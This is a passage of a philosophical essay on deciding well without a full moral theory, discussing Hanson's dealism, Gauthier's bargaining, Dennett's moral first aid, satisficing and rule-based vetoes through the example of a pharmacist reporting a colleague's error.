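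The other half of the argument is too quick, because a standard for sorting preferences need not be a moral theory. Some standards aren't moral at all. Ahmed wants to leave for the station at six, but he is wrong about how long the journey takes, and we can discount his preference by checking a timetable. Other standards are moral but far too limited to be a theory. "Malice doesn't count" would settle very little of what Ana had to decide about the tablets, and it doesn't explain why malice shouldn't count. Someone who adopts this rule concedes that one moral claim doesn't depend on her wants, but she can do that without adopting a theory such as utilitarianism.

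Hanson has challenged the division between preferences and standards. The economist Tyler Cowen had written that we must often judge people's preferences by values external to them. In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that if our moral choices are consistent, we can describe them as satisfying a set of moral preferences. Judging other people's preferences is then one more thing we prefer to do. This description works, but it fits everyone, including people who follow a moral theory. A strict Kantian who never lies reveals a preference for never lying, but he may have it only because he read Kant. The description therefore leaves open whether a theory shaped the preference, and it doesn't help someone who is still wondering which moral preferences to have. One of Hanson's readers also pointed out that people can choose deliberately and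 still be wrong about what is good, like many who stayed in crowded cities during the Plague.

### Hanson, Caplan and the word "usually"

In his earlier post *Minimal Morality* (2009), Hanson compared moral philosophy to fitting a curve through scattered points, where noisier data call for a simpler curve. He took moral intuitions to be very noisy because they change with the wording of a question and differ between people and cultures, so he looked for the simplest pattern in them. He found it in cases that nobody argues about, such as picking up a pencil you dropped and want back, or scratching an itch when no one will know or care. The pattern was that "usually it is fine to do what you want, to get what you want", to which he later added "if no one else cares".

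He thought this covered much of the rest of morality too. People who defend the rule against lying generally say that a lie harms those who believe it more than it benefits the liar. When onlookers disapprove of what someone does, one can treat their disapproval as a want and weigh it with the other wants.

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and friend of Hanson's, replied on Econlib (2009) that the theory depended on the word "usually". He argued that everybody always does what they want, so Hanson might as well have written that what people do is usually fine, which gives us no way to identify what isn't. The obvious exception is stopping other people from getting what they want, but some people want exactly that. Faced with Hitler or the fictional cannibal Hannibal Lecter, Hanson could say only "Let's make a deal", "I don't want that" or "OK", and Caplan concluded that Hanson's moral minimum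 was zero.

Hanson answered that he had been writing about which outcomes are good, not which actions are right. He counts a wish to see someone else's wishes frustrated like any other want, and weighs it against the victim's. This does give "usually" a meaning, since getting what you want makes things worse when others lose more than you gain. But it means he answered the charge of having no standard by adopting a very ambitious one, a general standard for weighing everyone's wants. Hanson himself placed it close to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible overall.

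The pencil example gives it little support. Commenters on Overcoming Bias objected that picking up a pencil is hardly a moral matter, and that if the example supports any rule, it is that each person may pursue her own wants, which an egoist would accept. Hanson replied that Joe also thinks it better for Ann to get what *she* wants when nobody else cares. That is fair, but cases in which nobody else cares don't show how to weigh Joe's wants against Ann's. Another reader of the blog suggested that some intuitions may be less noisy than others, perhaps those that thoughtful people hold widely and firmly. We could then trust our intuition that malicious desires shouldn't count, even if we distrust most of our other moral intuitions. Hanson agreed that one might argue this, but he still thought intuitions about what is good were usually rather noisy.

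The two men had debated publicly a few weeks before this exchange. In *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, Caplan applied the economist's test of efficiency, which adds up what each person would pay to bring about or prevent a change. If six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for the Holocaust, and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it, the Holocaust passes the test by $5.4 trillion. In his other example, a millionaire cannibal wants to buy 10,000 penniless orphans from a slave trader. Because the orphans cannot outbid him, it is efficient for him to buy and eat them.

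In a comment on Caplan's account of the debate, Hanson objected that he did not claim efficiency gave acceptable results in every individual case. He recommended that people agree to follow it across many topics for a long time, because gains and losses would then tend to even out and nearly everyone would end up better off. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted this and quoted the old reply that nothing guarantees the early losers a later win. The orphans, for example, lose because they have no money, and if they survive until the next case, they will still have none.

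### Morality as one want among many

Hanson also has a defence that does not rely on any claim about what is good. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he notes that some people advise us on what we should do, while others, such as lawyers, doctors and financial planners, help us get what we want. Being moral is one of the things we want, but we often give it up for something else. Perhaps we ought to cut carbon emissions drastically for the sake of wildlife and distant generations. Economists recommend a modest tax because, in Hanson's view, they give morality only as much weight as people actually give it.

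Hanson calls this approach dealism, and in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* he describes it as a way of talking about policy in which people who want different things share advisers. The advisers look for the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. If the present arrangement falls short of that frontier, some change could benefit everybody. Hanson stresses that dealism does not claim that satisfying wants is morally right. The advisers are useful because people want to get more of what they want.

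A dealist therefore doesn't have to sort preferences. People can bring moral, selfish and spiteful wishes to a negotiation and see how far a deal can satisfy them. In *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, Hanson says it is not a neutral adviser's place to tell people they should want something else.

Caplan's *The Deal Delusion* (2012), a post on Econlib, criticises dealism, beginning with Hanson's own record of proposing unusual policies for decades without seeing one adopted. That is a poor argument against deals in general, since the proposals may have been too strange or Hanson too blunt in presenting them. Caplan's other points are better. People often have more effective ways to get what they want, including persuasion, trickery and bullying. Catholics would be baffled if the Pope offered to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he tells them it is wrong. A man who bumps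 into an angry drunk should apologise rather than offer money. A dealist can accept all of this by counting sermons and apologies as tools, but he has more trouble explaining what is wrong with bullying when it works. He can say that fights waste resources, but a bully who expects to win easily doesn't waste much.

Caplan also suspected that dealism was a disguised moral view, and that Hanson really believed it right to keep agreements and wrong to fight somebody who offers a reasonable deal. Caplan reported on Econlib (2012) that Hanson had granted much of his critique. Still, an adviser can arrange deals without holding any moral belief about them. The moral choice comes earlier, when the adviser decides whom to advise. An adviser who is neutral between the cannibal and the slave trader, but leaves out the orphans, has already treated the orphans as goods rather than as parties to the deal.

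Deals also don't automatically benefit everyone. Caplan (2010) pointed out that some people will always prefer the status quo to the efficient outcome, and that ignoring them doesn't change this. Hanson concedes that once the parties have reached the frontier, any further move along it helps one person and hurts another. His advisers can tell people where the frontier is, but the parties have to fight or bargain over where on it they end up.

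### Letting agreement decide

Perhaps agreement could sort preferences. Nobody would rule out a wish in advance, but people could act on a wish that hurts others only if those others consented. Torturers would then be stopped because their victims would not consent, and nobody would need a theory of what is wrong with torture.

This changes the contest for the hospital's training course. Suppose the earlier numbers are hundreds of pounds, so the place is worth £1,000 to Ann and £800 to Ben, and Carl dislikes people like Ann enough to add £300 to Ben's bid. If the hospital sells the place to the highest bidders, Ben and Carl can together offer up to £1,100 and outbid Ann. But if Ann owns the place from the start, they must buy it from her, and she will accept anything over £1,000. At £1,050, all three are better off by their own judgment, and Ann profits from Carl's dislike even though it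 counts in full.

Some people will still find the deal ugly. *Morality, Economics, and the Problem with Preferences*, an essay on libertarianism.org, recalls Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun*, in which a black family is about to move into a white suburb and the future neighbours pool their money to buy the house back. The family can refuse the offer, but the essay denies that this makes the two sides' preferences morally equal. A supporter of bargaining can answer that the family's right to refuse protects them well enough, and that the insult, though real, costs the neighbours money.

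But something has to establish that right. Ann does well only if the place is hers, and the family does well only if the house is theirs. One commenter on the debate objected that Caplan's Nazi example ignored who owned the Jews' lives. If the Jews owned their own lives and valued them above anything the Nazis would pay, the Holocaust created no surplus. Caplan replied that Hanson's method could begin from any existing state of affairs, including one in which a slave trader owns 10,000 orphans.

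### Gauthier's attempt

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people would arrive at morality by bargaining, even if they cared nothing for one another. His theory is a form of contractarianism, the view that moral rules are the rules people would agree to for their mutual benefit. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, quotes Gauthier's claim that reason can generate morality from "the non-moral premises of rational choice". If he is right, bargaining will give everyone a reason to be moral, whatever they want.

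Gauthier first has to explain why anyone keeps an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to cover a weekend shift for each other. Covering a shift leaves a person 1 unit worse off and being covered leaves them 3 better off, so if both keep their word, each gains 2. But whatever Ben does, Ana is 1 better off if she stays at home, and the same is true for Ben. If each does what is individually best, both stay at home and neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Darwall (2022) explains in *Rational Agent* that, for Gauthier, the theory of always maximising one's own utility, or preference satisfaction, is in a way self-defeating. People who live by it are likely to do worse, by its own measure, than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements.

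Gauthier therefore recommends constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps such agreements with people who are also disposed to keep them, even when she could gain by cheating. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain among similar people, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it.

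Carlsmith, on his blog Hands and Cities, doubts the step from one stage to the other. He imagines that Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you disposed, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it and take the money home. Then your roommate makes a breakthrough on her jigsaw puzzle and shouts "Eureka!" It was rational to acquire the disposition, but pulling out your hair now hardly seems rational.

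You did at least make that agreement, whereas Gauthier asks people to keep to terms they *would* have reached in a bargaining session that never took place. Carlsmith replies that you would also have signed many of Ed's other contracts, so Gauthier needs a reason to single out this imaginary session. Gauthier answers that keeping its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this attractive, but a ruthless egoist may have no interest in voluntary associations, and for such a person Gauthier has replaced an argument from self-interest with a liberal ideal.

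### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two parties can share 100 units if they agree on how to divide them. If they don't agree, each gets only its fallback, which is whatever it can secure without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. Gauthier used a different rule, but it gives the same answers in the cases below.

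If both fallbacks are 0 and the first party gets *x*, the product is *x* × (100 − *x*). A 60–40 split gives 2,400, and a 50–50 split gives the maximum, 2,500.

Now suppose the first party has a fallback of 40 while the other still has 0. The product becomes (*x* − 40) × (100 − *x*). An equal split would give only 10 × 50, or 500. The largest product is 30 × 30, or 900, when the first party gets 70 and the other gets 30. Each party gets its fallback plus half of the 60 units the deal adds, so the first party gets more only because it would have more without a deal.

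Nash's rule takes no account of where the 40 came from, so the first party gets the same share whether it planted an orchard or robbed a neighbour. A threat can have the same effect as a fallback of 40. Suppose both start from 0 again, but the first party will burn down the other's barn, worth 40, if the talks fail. The other's fallback is now −40, so the product is *x* × (140 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 70, the same amount the first party got with a fallback of 40. A commenter on Hanson's blog had this kind of case in mind when he complained that a morality of bargains favours any powerful actor with a large threat advantage.

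Gauthier disallows the threat by requiring the parties to respect what he calls the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke, before they start bargaining. Roughly, nobody may make others worse off than they would have been without interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off in the same way. The proviso removes the barn from the calculation and restores the 50-50 split, but it lets the orchard's owner keep 70. Carlsmith calls it a "proto-morality" because it binds people before they have agreed to anything.

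The proviso keeps people from gaining by arson, but it makes the bargain begin from a moral standard that the arsonist has no evident reason to accept. The original problem therefore returns as a question about what each party may bring to the bargain. The blog Bayesian Investor (2017) defends a kind of dealism that gives special weight to deals everyone could adopt, and says that it depends less on initial conditions than contractarianism does. Most people have property that could be burned, so few would support a universal rule that rewarded arson. But an arsonist with no such property could ask why the rule has to suit everyone.

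### People with nothing to offer

If a newborn baby is in the room while the two parties divide their 100 units, the baby gets nothing. It cannot offer or refuse anything, so its needs don't appear in the product. One of the parties may love the baby and give it 10 of her 70 units, but then the baby depends on her affection, and the agreement gives it no claim of its own.

Her affection may also weaken her bargaining position. Suppose that the baby will be looked after under any deal but will suffer if the talks fail, and that she minds that suffering as much as losing 20 units. Her fallback is then worth 20 to her instead of 40, and Nash's rule gives her 60 units instead of 70. The other 10 go to the other party, who doesn't share her concern for the baby.

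In *My current practical ethics*, Drescher treats everyday moral principles as the messy result of negotiation between people with different preferences, and has the same worry about this view. If moral progress is a contract among those who contribute to a civilisation, it leaves out beings who can suffer but cannot contribute. The bargainers can include some of them, as Cohen (2008) argues they could do for some animals, but beings with no say would still depend on the bargainers choosing to do so.

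The test also includes the wrong parties. Carlsmith imagines a system with no consciousness that has something useful to trade and "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. On Gauthier's account, your reason to leave the gummy bears at home is of the same type as your reason not to beat up a homeless man for fun, because both concern what you lose by being a bad partner. Most people who felt guilty about the beating would think mostly about the man they hurt rather than the deals they might miss.

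Carlsmith once thought this objection was close to decisive but now finds it less convincing. Gauthier allows people to be kind for the homeless man's sake. He also wants an argument he can give to the attacker who doesn't care about the man, and a person who thinks all reasons depend on what someone cares about has little else to offer that attacker.

*Resource-Rational Contractualism*, by a group of psychologists, uses the idea of agreement more modestly. It proposes that people cannot negotiate every encounter, so they use familiar moral rules as shortcuts to the arrangements that bargaining would produce. Much of our moral thinking may well work this way. That would help to explain why Ana and Ben cover each other's shifts without a contract, but it would not give the attacker a reason to behave.

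How much this matters depends on what someone wanted from agreement. A dealist adviser can accept the 70/30 split because he never called it fair. But anyone who says that preferences become legitimate by surviving a bargain must first say who may take part and what they may threaten, and bargaining cannot settle either question.

### A small set of shared rules

Another reply is that a minimal morality is enough. On this view, people share a few basic requirements, such as not harming others and keeping their word, and beyond these they live by their own ideals. One person may give most of her income to strangers while her neighbour breeds roses, and neither is making a mistake. People commonly think about having children in this way already. They believe that anyone is free not to have children, but that those who do must look after them well, whatever else they want to do with their lives.

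The minimum is supposed to bind Carl even if he would prefer that it didn't. If he asks why, its defenders can say that it is a convention that serves nearly everyone and that the others will enforce it. They are then relying on joint strategy, and have no further reason to offer someone strong enough to ignore it. If they instead say that harming people is wrong regardless of what he wants, they hold a moral principle.

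Someone can accept that principle and still deny having a *consistent moral philosophy*, because the principle leaves most of life open and isn't meant to explain every case. It would be a problem for someone who claimed to use nothing but preferences.

The greater difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as harm. The man who wants to keep women out of certain jobs thinks he is protecting them. Ana thinks he is harming her, and they can't settle which of them is right with only the rule "do no harm". They could agree to leave each other's careers alone, but that would require him to give up what he regards as a duty without requiring her to give up anything she wants. The moral minimum therefore stays small only while people broadly agree about what belongs in it.

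### Deciding one case at a time

One can also reject particular preferences without any general test, as Caplan does. In the debate, he attributed his grotesque examples to a flaw in all moral theories that fit into one sentence, and he proposed starting from concrete cases instead. For example, he said it would be wrong to walk across the stage and punch Hanson, but fine if Hanson had agreed to box him. In that case it would probably be wrong not to try, because the audience would feel cheated. From such cases he works towards modest generalisations, such as that starting violence or taking people's property is normally wrong.

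Caplan uses "normally" here much as Hanson used "usually". The word allows for exceptions, which Caplan finds by looking at cases, and he says openly that he has no formula for them. He would rather be vaguely right than precisely wrong. But one of his readers objected that what seems obvious varies from person to person, and that he was building a moral system to fit his own reactions. Nearly everybody reacts alike to Caplan's favourite cases, in which someone starts a fight or a robbery, but these cases help him less when he moves on to taxes.

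Reasoning in this way means accepting that some judgements about particular cases count regardless of what the person involved prefers. This is a concession to morality, but it doesn't yet require a moral theory, and philosophers called particularists think sound judgement never requires one. Someone who wants only to act decently can easily make that concession. An anti-realist such as Marks can even describe the judgements as his own attitudes, though he then gives up the claim that the cannibal has made a mistake.

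People are pushed towards something more general when two of their verdicts seem to clash. Ana discounts her pleasure at Ben's trouble, but she sympathises with the woman who wants her employer punished for cheating her of her wages. Ben might ask Ana why one person's ill will counts and another's doesn't. She could say that the employer wronged the woman, while Ben had done nothing to Ana except be sure of himself. That reason is general, so she would have to apply it to the next such case or find a difference. But it covers little besides grudges, and it would not have told her whether to report the tablets.

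## Choosing rough rules and knowing when to stop deliberating

Ana had until six that afternoon to decide about the tablets, and she spent most of the afternoon filling prescriptions. People who do without a moral theory often point to this kind of time pressure, because a theory that takes a week to apply can't help someone who has only a few hours.

Utilitarians were already answering this complaint in 1861, when John Stuart Mill wrote that critics said there was no time, before acting, to work out how each possible act would affect everyone's happiness. He replied that navigation is still based on astronomy even though sailors don't calculate the Nautical Almanac at sea. Astronomers calculate this yearly book of tables in advance, and navigators use it to look up the positions of the sun, the moon and the main stars at any moment. Mill thought that people similarly set out in life with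 their minds already made up on the common questions of right and wrong. A theory can then justify their rules even if they never consult it.

If Mill was right, there may have been a theory behind Ana's rules all along. Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, argued that Mill's comparison of ethics to navigation fails. No ethical theory has been accepted nearly as widely as astronomy, and nobody has a procedure for finding the right act like the one navigators use to find a ship's position. Astronomers also actually calculated their tables, whereas Mill only supposed that someone could derive "keep your promises" from the greatest happiness principle, and no utilitarian has ever done so.

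Dennett found a closer comparison in weather forecasting. Forecasters in the 1980s divided the air over North America into about 100,000 cells, and the largest supercomputers struggled to work out how the cells would affect one another. A forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes thirty-six hours to compute. Dennett imagines a weather bureau with a proven method that needs a month of computing to predict the next day's weather. Its staff make the daily forecast without the computers, by looking over the maps, applying their favourite sayings about red skies and aching joints, and taking a vote. Dennett thinks ethics is like this, but without an agreed theory comparable to the forecasters' physics.

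More computation might not help in ethics, because the consequences of an act have no natural end. Dennett asks whether the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was good or bad. It may have frightened the industry into preventing something worse, or it may have led people to burn more coal. Seven years later he could not say, and he doubted that waiting longer would settle it. Life has no endpoint like checkmate from which to reason backwards. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who showed that two utilitarians with the same information about famine, Garrett Hardin and Peter Singer, gave opposite advice about sending food.

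Kantians face this problem too. They test the principle behind an act, which Kant called its maxim, by asking whether everyone could follow it. But Ana's report fits many maxims, such as "report every error", "report errors that could kill" and "report a friend only after telling him", so she would need a way to decide which to test.

A defender of Mill could answer that his theory may still justify the everyday rules even if nobody has proved it, just as bridges stood up before anyone could calculate the forces in them. This is fair, but people trusted those bridges because they stood up. If nobody has derived the everyday rules from a theory, our confidence in them must come from somewhere else. Dennett compares them to *The Old Farmer's Almanac*, an unsystematic collection of sayings that even the experts use.

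### How much there would be to compute

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke uses a salad bar to show how quickly the time needed to deliberate can grow. You want the best salad, but the taste of each ingredient depends on what else is in the bowl. You may love pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and still hate them together. To be certain of the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so three ingredients make 7 salads and thirty make 1,073,741,823. At one salad per second, thirty ingredients would take about 34 years, and each further ingredient would double the time. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows this quickly.

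Moral choices can have the same structure. Suppose there are thirty things Ana could do or not do about the tablets, such as telling Ben, ringing the ward or moving the boxes herself. Their effects depend on one another. For example, telling Ben is kinder before she reports him than afterwards in front of the nurses. So she would have to compare whole plans, and there are over a billion of them.

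Stenseke examined the problems that consequentialists, followers of moral rules and virtue ethicists try to solve, and found that most are intractable, especially when the agent must satisfy the theory perfectly. Consequentialists have to compare too many plans and infer too many causes. People who follow rules have to work out what the rules imply, what their words mean and how others will respond. Virtue ethicists depend on learning, which can require an impractical amount of experience. Stenseke was mainly interested in machines that make moral decisions, and he concluded that a perfect one is impossible.

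These results are about finding the perfect answer in the worst case, and an ordinary afternoon is usually easier to plan. Most of Ana's thirty options don't affect one another much, so she can consider them separately. If she looked for the plan that best satisfied everything she wants, she would still have a billion plans to compare, so deciding by preferences doesn't make the search easier. Lack of time is therefore a reason not to maximise anything, whether happiness or one's own satisfaction.

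### A quarter of a million applicants

To show what people do instead, Dennett asks us to imagine a philosophy department that must award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. By the deadline, 250,000 people have applied, each with a thick file of written work and testimonials. Every applicant has a right to equal consideration, and the department has promised to choose the best. But reading all the files would stop its teaching and spend all the prize money on assessors.

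When Dennett put this problem to colleagues, most soon settled on some mixture of methods. The department could make a first cut using a few easily checked signs, such as grades, the number of philosophy courses taken or even the weight of the file. It could then choose 50 or 100 of the remaining files by lottery, read them carefully and vote.

This procedure will almost certainly miss the best candidate, and several of the losers could probably persuade a jury that they were better than the winner. Dennett thinks all decisions under time pressure work this way. People have more information than they can use, so they discard most of it by crude tests and leave part of the result to chance, though they are still responsible for it. They then tidy up the result and live with second thoughts. He sees the same pattern in the meeting where the department chose its procedure. The chairman ignored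 some members who may have had the best ideas, and each member had to drop most of her own thoughts to follow the discussion.

Dennett warns that the claim that a rough procedure is the best possible under the circumstances easily shrinks to the much weaker claim that nobody present could think of anything better. He calls this the Panglossian slide, after the character in Voltaire who held that ours is the best of all possible worlds. The warning applies to anyone who defends rough rules by pointing to human limits. A department's deadline for choosing a fellow, for example, doesn't justify one rough rule over another, because it would equally excuse choosing by the length of the candidates' surnames.

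### Good enough

Dennett credits the economist Herbert Simon with first analysing this pattern, which Simon named satisficing. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes someone who forms an idea of how good an option she should hope for, then searches until she finds one that meets that standard. She raises the standard if good options turn out to be common and lowers it if they are rare.

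This differs from maximising in a hurry in what a person needs to know. A maximiser with little time keeps searching for as long as another hour is worth more than what she gives up for it, so she has to estimate what that hour would turn up. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man selling his house, who must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. Suppose that every day somebody offers him $14,000, $15,000 or $16,000, each equally likely, and he has to sell by the third day. On the third day he will take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore refuse $14,000, which makes the second day worth about $15,333 to him. So on the first day he should turn down $15,000 and hold out for $16,000.

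If instead four offers in five were for $14,000, and the other two prices were equally likely, waiting would be worth only $14,540, and he should take $15,000 at once. The best policy depends on the odds of offers he hasn't seen. Simon's seller doesn't know these odds or try to work them out. He starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts his price until somebody meets it.

*Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) applies the idea to moral behaviour. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, uses "satisficing" for any shortcut that ignores some of the information and doesn't try to compute a best answer. He denies that shortcuts are always second best. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of dividing money optimally among investments, but he split his own retirement investments equally. Later research found that the equal split did better than his method, even when the method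 used ten years of stock prices. With fifty investments, the method would need about 500 years of prices to do better. It requires many estimates, and the errors in them do more harm than the crudeness of the equal split.

Estimates of how an act will affect everybody are surely worse than estimates of share prices, so a simple moral rule might do better than trying to calculate, for the same reason. But investors can compare how much money each method made. There is no such figure for Ana's report, and nobody can show that one moral rule did better than another without first saying what counts as doing well. *Three Tools for Moral First Aid* similarly criticizes Dennett for lacking an adequate ideal by which to measure moral success, and proposes the philosopher John Dewey's ideal of democracy.

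Gigerenzer claims only to tell people how they can reach their moral goals, not what those goals should be, and he thinks the same shortcuts lead to good and bad behaviour. People who do what most of their peers do will give to charity in one town and discriminate against minorities in another. Many people also stick with the default. Only about 12% of Germans had signed an organ donor card, while 99.9% of Austrians were potential donors, because Germans had to opt in and Austrians had to opt out. Even a fair-minded rule can have an unfair result. If parents divide their time equally among three children every day, the middle child ends up with less in total than the others, who each have some years with fewer siblings at home.

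Ana's habit of going to the person first also depends on its surroundings. It works in a pharmacy where people admit their mistakes, but it would be a bad rule with a colleague who would use the warning to alter the records.

### Words that end an argument

A person who stops at the first good enough option still has to stop thinking about whether it is good enough. Dennett compares the mind to a committee, which needs members who raise the right considerations quickly. It also needs ways to shut them up, which he calls conversation-stoppers. His examples include "But that would be murder", "But that would be to break a promise" and "But that would do more harm than good". Intelligent people won't obey a magic word, so a stopper has to sound like a reason while discouraging further discussion.

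If we justify stopping at one point rather than another, someone could ask us to justify that justification. Suppose Ana wonders whether to think for another ten minutes. Working this out would take some of the ten minutes, and she would first have to decide whether it was worth working out. At some point she has to stop without having proved that it's the right time to stop. Dennett still leaves every stopper open to criticism. He expects people to surround their stoppers with doctrines that would not survive a long examination but usually hold up for long enough. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts". Dennett suggests that they may be good nonsense because the stilts keep them above most arguments.

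Further thought can also make matters worse. Dennett borrows a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who held back get nothing. Nobody should press, and twenty people who never thought of pressing would collect $1,000 each. But someone who thinks further may begin to doubt the others. If each of the other nineteen has a 5% chance of pressing, holding back is still worth about $377 on average. At 12% it is worth only about $88, which is less than the $100 for pressing. The others can do the same calculation, and the quicker they are, the sooner they will start to worry.

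Stoppers also keep people from starting to deliberate. Most ethical systems can easily deal with a man drowning in front of you, but every day, as Dennett says, we hear a thousand cries for help, complete with information about how to respond. Nobody could rank them all, and most people ignore nearly all of them without having decided to. Ana, for example, went home that evening without wondering whether some other hospital needed her more. Dennett calls the habits that shield us from these cries "indefensible" but doubts that finite creatures could do without them.

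Piper (2018), in *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers*, agrees that conversation-stoppers help in practice but argues that habitual suspicion of them has moral and philosophical benefits. The forum post *Conversation Halters* is more critical and describes cutting off debate as "rarely the wisest way to think". Its list of suspect moves includes appeals to humility, personal freedom and unquestionable authority.

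Ana's case shows the danger. Ben could have told her, "But that would be going behind a colleague's back." This sounds much like "But that would be to break a promise", and if she had accepted it, she would have stopped thinking just before she got to the patients. Always questioning such stoppers is dangerous too, because the person who most wants to re-examine "But that would be murder" may have a motive. A sensible compromise, which Dennett's account allows, is to obey a stopper under pressure and question it later, when nothing depends on the answer. But if the decision can't be reversed, questioning the stopper later is too late.

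### "Don't be terrible" as a veto

"Don't be terrible" is a conversation-stopper that works as a veto, forbidding some acts and leaving the agent's preferences to choose among the rest. Once Ana has ruled out keeping quiet, the rule doesn't affect whether she tells Ben over coffee or by telephone. Simon's simplest model of choice is similar, because it sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. But the seller in his example lowers the price he will accept when offers are poor, and the rule stops working as a veto if someone similarly counts fewer acts as terrible whenever decency becomes difficult.

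It may seem irrational to refuse even to weigh an act that could do some good. Suppose that months have passed since Ana's report and the two boxes still sit side by side. She thinks of a clever plan. She will send a ward the wrong strength on purpose, when a careful nurse is on duty. The nurse will notice, the hospital will have a second incident on its hands, and somebody will finally move the boxes. Let the plan gain 10 if her reasoning is sound and lose 200 if it isn't, perhaps because the nurse is off sick and a patient takes the tablets. Refusing counts as 0. If *p* is the chance that her reasoning is wrong, the plan is worth on average

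10 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p* = 10 − 210*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 10/210, or about 4.8%. If the chance of error is higher, she should refuse. Few people are reliable enough to stay below that level often. If the plan depends on five separate assumptions and Ana is 99% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is about 95.1%, so the chance of error is 4.9% and she should still refuse.

If she did this sum for each plan instead of having a veto, she would be estimating the chance of error with the same judgement that produced the plan. When she is pleased with her idea and angry with her managers, she may put the chance at 2% when it is really 10%. At 2% the plan gains 5.8 on average, and at 10% it loses 11. With a veto, she relies on a decision she made before she had a plan to defend.

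The veto can also do more harm than good. Suppose Ana has a hundred such plans in her life. If ten of them rest on a mistake, carrying them all out would gain 900 and lose 2,000, so the veto prevents a net loss of 1,100. If only one does, carrying them all out would gain 990 and lose 200, so the veto prevents a net gain of 790. The rule therefore does the most harm when the person following it has excellent judgement. She may also never learn that her judgement is excellent, because she never tries the plans.

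The veto does much more harm when holding back is also dangerous. One night Ana is alone in the pharmacy and a patient is dying. The drug that might save him requires a doctor's signature, and no doctor answers. Pharmacists learn to regard handing out a powerful drug on their own authority as a terrible thing to do. If the act gains *G* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, refusing is better only when the chance of error exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 200, that threshold is 50%. If Ana is 90% sure of the drug, and her confidence is justified, supplying it is worth 160 on average, and the patient will probably die if she follows the veto.

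Letting him die also seems terrible, but forbidding that too would change the rule. A veto on acts alone always permits doing nothing. If it also covers omissions, it may forbid everything Ana could do, and she will have to judge the case some other way.

The formula also favours people who promise enormous gains. With a gain of 10,000 and a loss of 200, one should refuse only if the chance of error exceeds 98%. Some of the worst things people have done were supposed to bring about a perfect society. A defender of the veto should answer that the reasoning that may be wrong includes the estimate of the gain.

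### What counts as terrible

Somebody still has to decide which acts are terrible. Ana could go by shared custom, which her colleagues already know, but then the veto can be no better than the custom. Gigerenzer mentions communities that expect a father to kill his daughter if she has sex before marriage, and there the neighbours may think it terrible of him to spare her. In the Bible, Lot offered his daughters to a mob to protect two guests, because hospitality was such a serious duty. Customs also change. Europeans long regarded eating meat and smoking near other people as matters of taste, and many no longer do.

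A person's feelings are quick and can correct custom, since a father may be horrified by what his neighbours expect of him. But Ana feels more for a patient she has met than for one she hasn't, and the man whose upbringing made him ashamed of loving men may feel horror at something harmless. Horror also wears off with repetition, so a pharmacist who has covered up three errors may feel very little about the fourth.

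The remaining possibility is that Ana's rule depends on a moral theory. Perhaps she thinks an act is terrible if it seriously harms someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. This explains why she shouldn't send out the wrong tablets on purpose, and why there is nothing terrible about a man loving a man. If she used this principle to settle and explain every case, she would have the beginnings of a moral theory. But she would soon need exceptions. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence harms him without his agreement, and so does a court that sends a violent man to prison. These exceptions don't follow from her principle, so it can't fully explain which acts she calls terrible.

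Most people probably learned what "terrible" means from examples such as torture, betrayal or leaving a small child in a hot car, and they apply the word to whatever seems similar. That is enough for the clearest cases, where a veto on terrible actions is most useful. In less clear cases, a person who badly wants to do something can usually persuade herself that it isn't quite terrible. If the veto has never stopped her from doing something she wanted to do, she may not be following it.

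### Hare's two levels

The utilitarian R. M. Hare developed Mill's reply into a full theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow the fairly simple principles they grew up with and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they choose those principles by asking which ones would have the best consequences if people accepted them. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think critically about every case and would need no rules, and a "prole", who can't think critically at all. He thought real people are somewhere in between, and should generally keep to their principles under pressure and examine them when they have time or when two of them conflict.

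On this view, "don't be terrible" is a good rule because it is justified on utilitarian grounds for creatures like us. Ana should refuse to stage the error even in the rare case where it would have worked, because people who refuse such plans do more good in the long run than people who trust their own cleverness. The argument about the 4.8% seems to be critical thinking of this kind, since it is a numerical comparison of the outcomes of a policy of refusing and a policy of calculating.

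An anti-theorist can accept the arithmetic without being a utilitarian. The 200 may stand for how much Ana minds when a patient is harmed, and she can mind this without believing that everyone's happiness counts equally. She would then be choosing a strategy by its results, as she does when she speaks to people directly.

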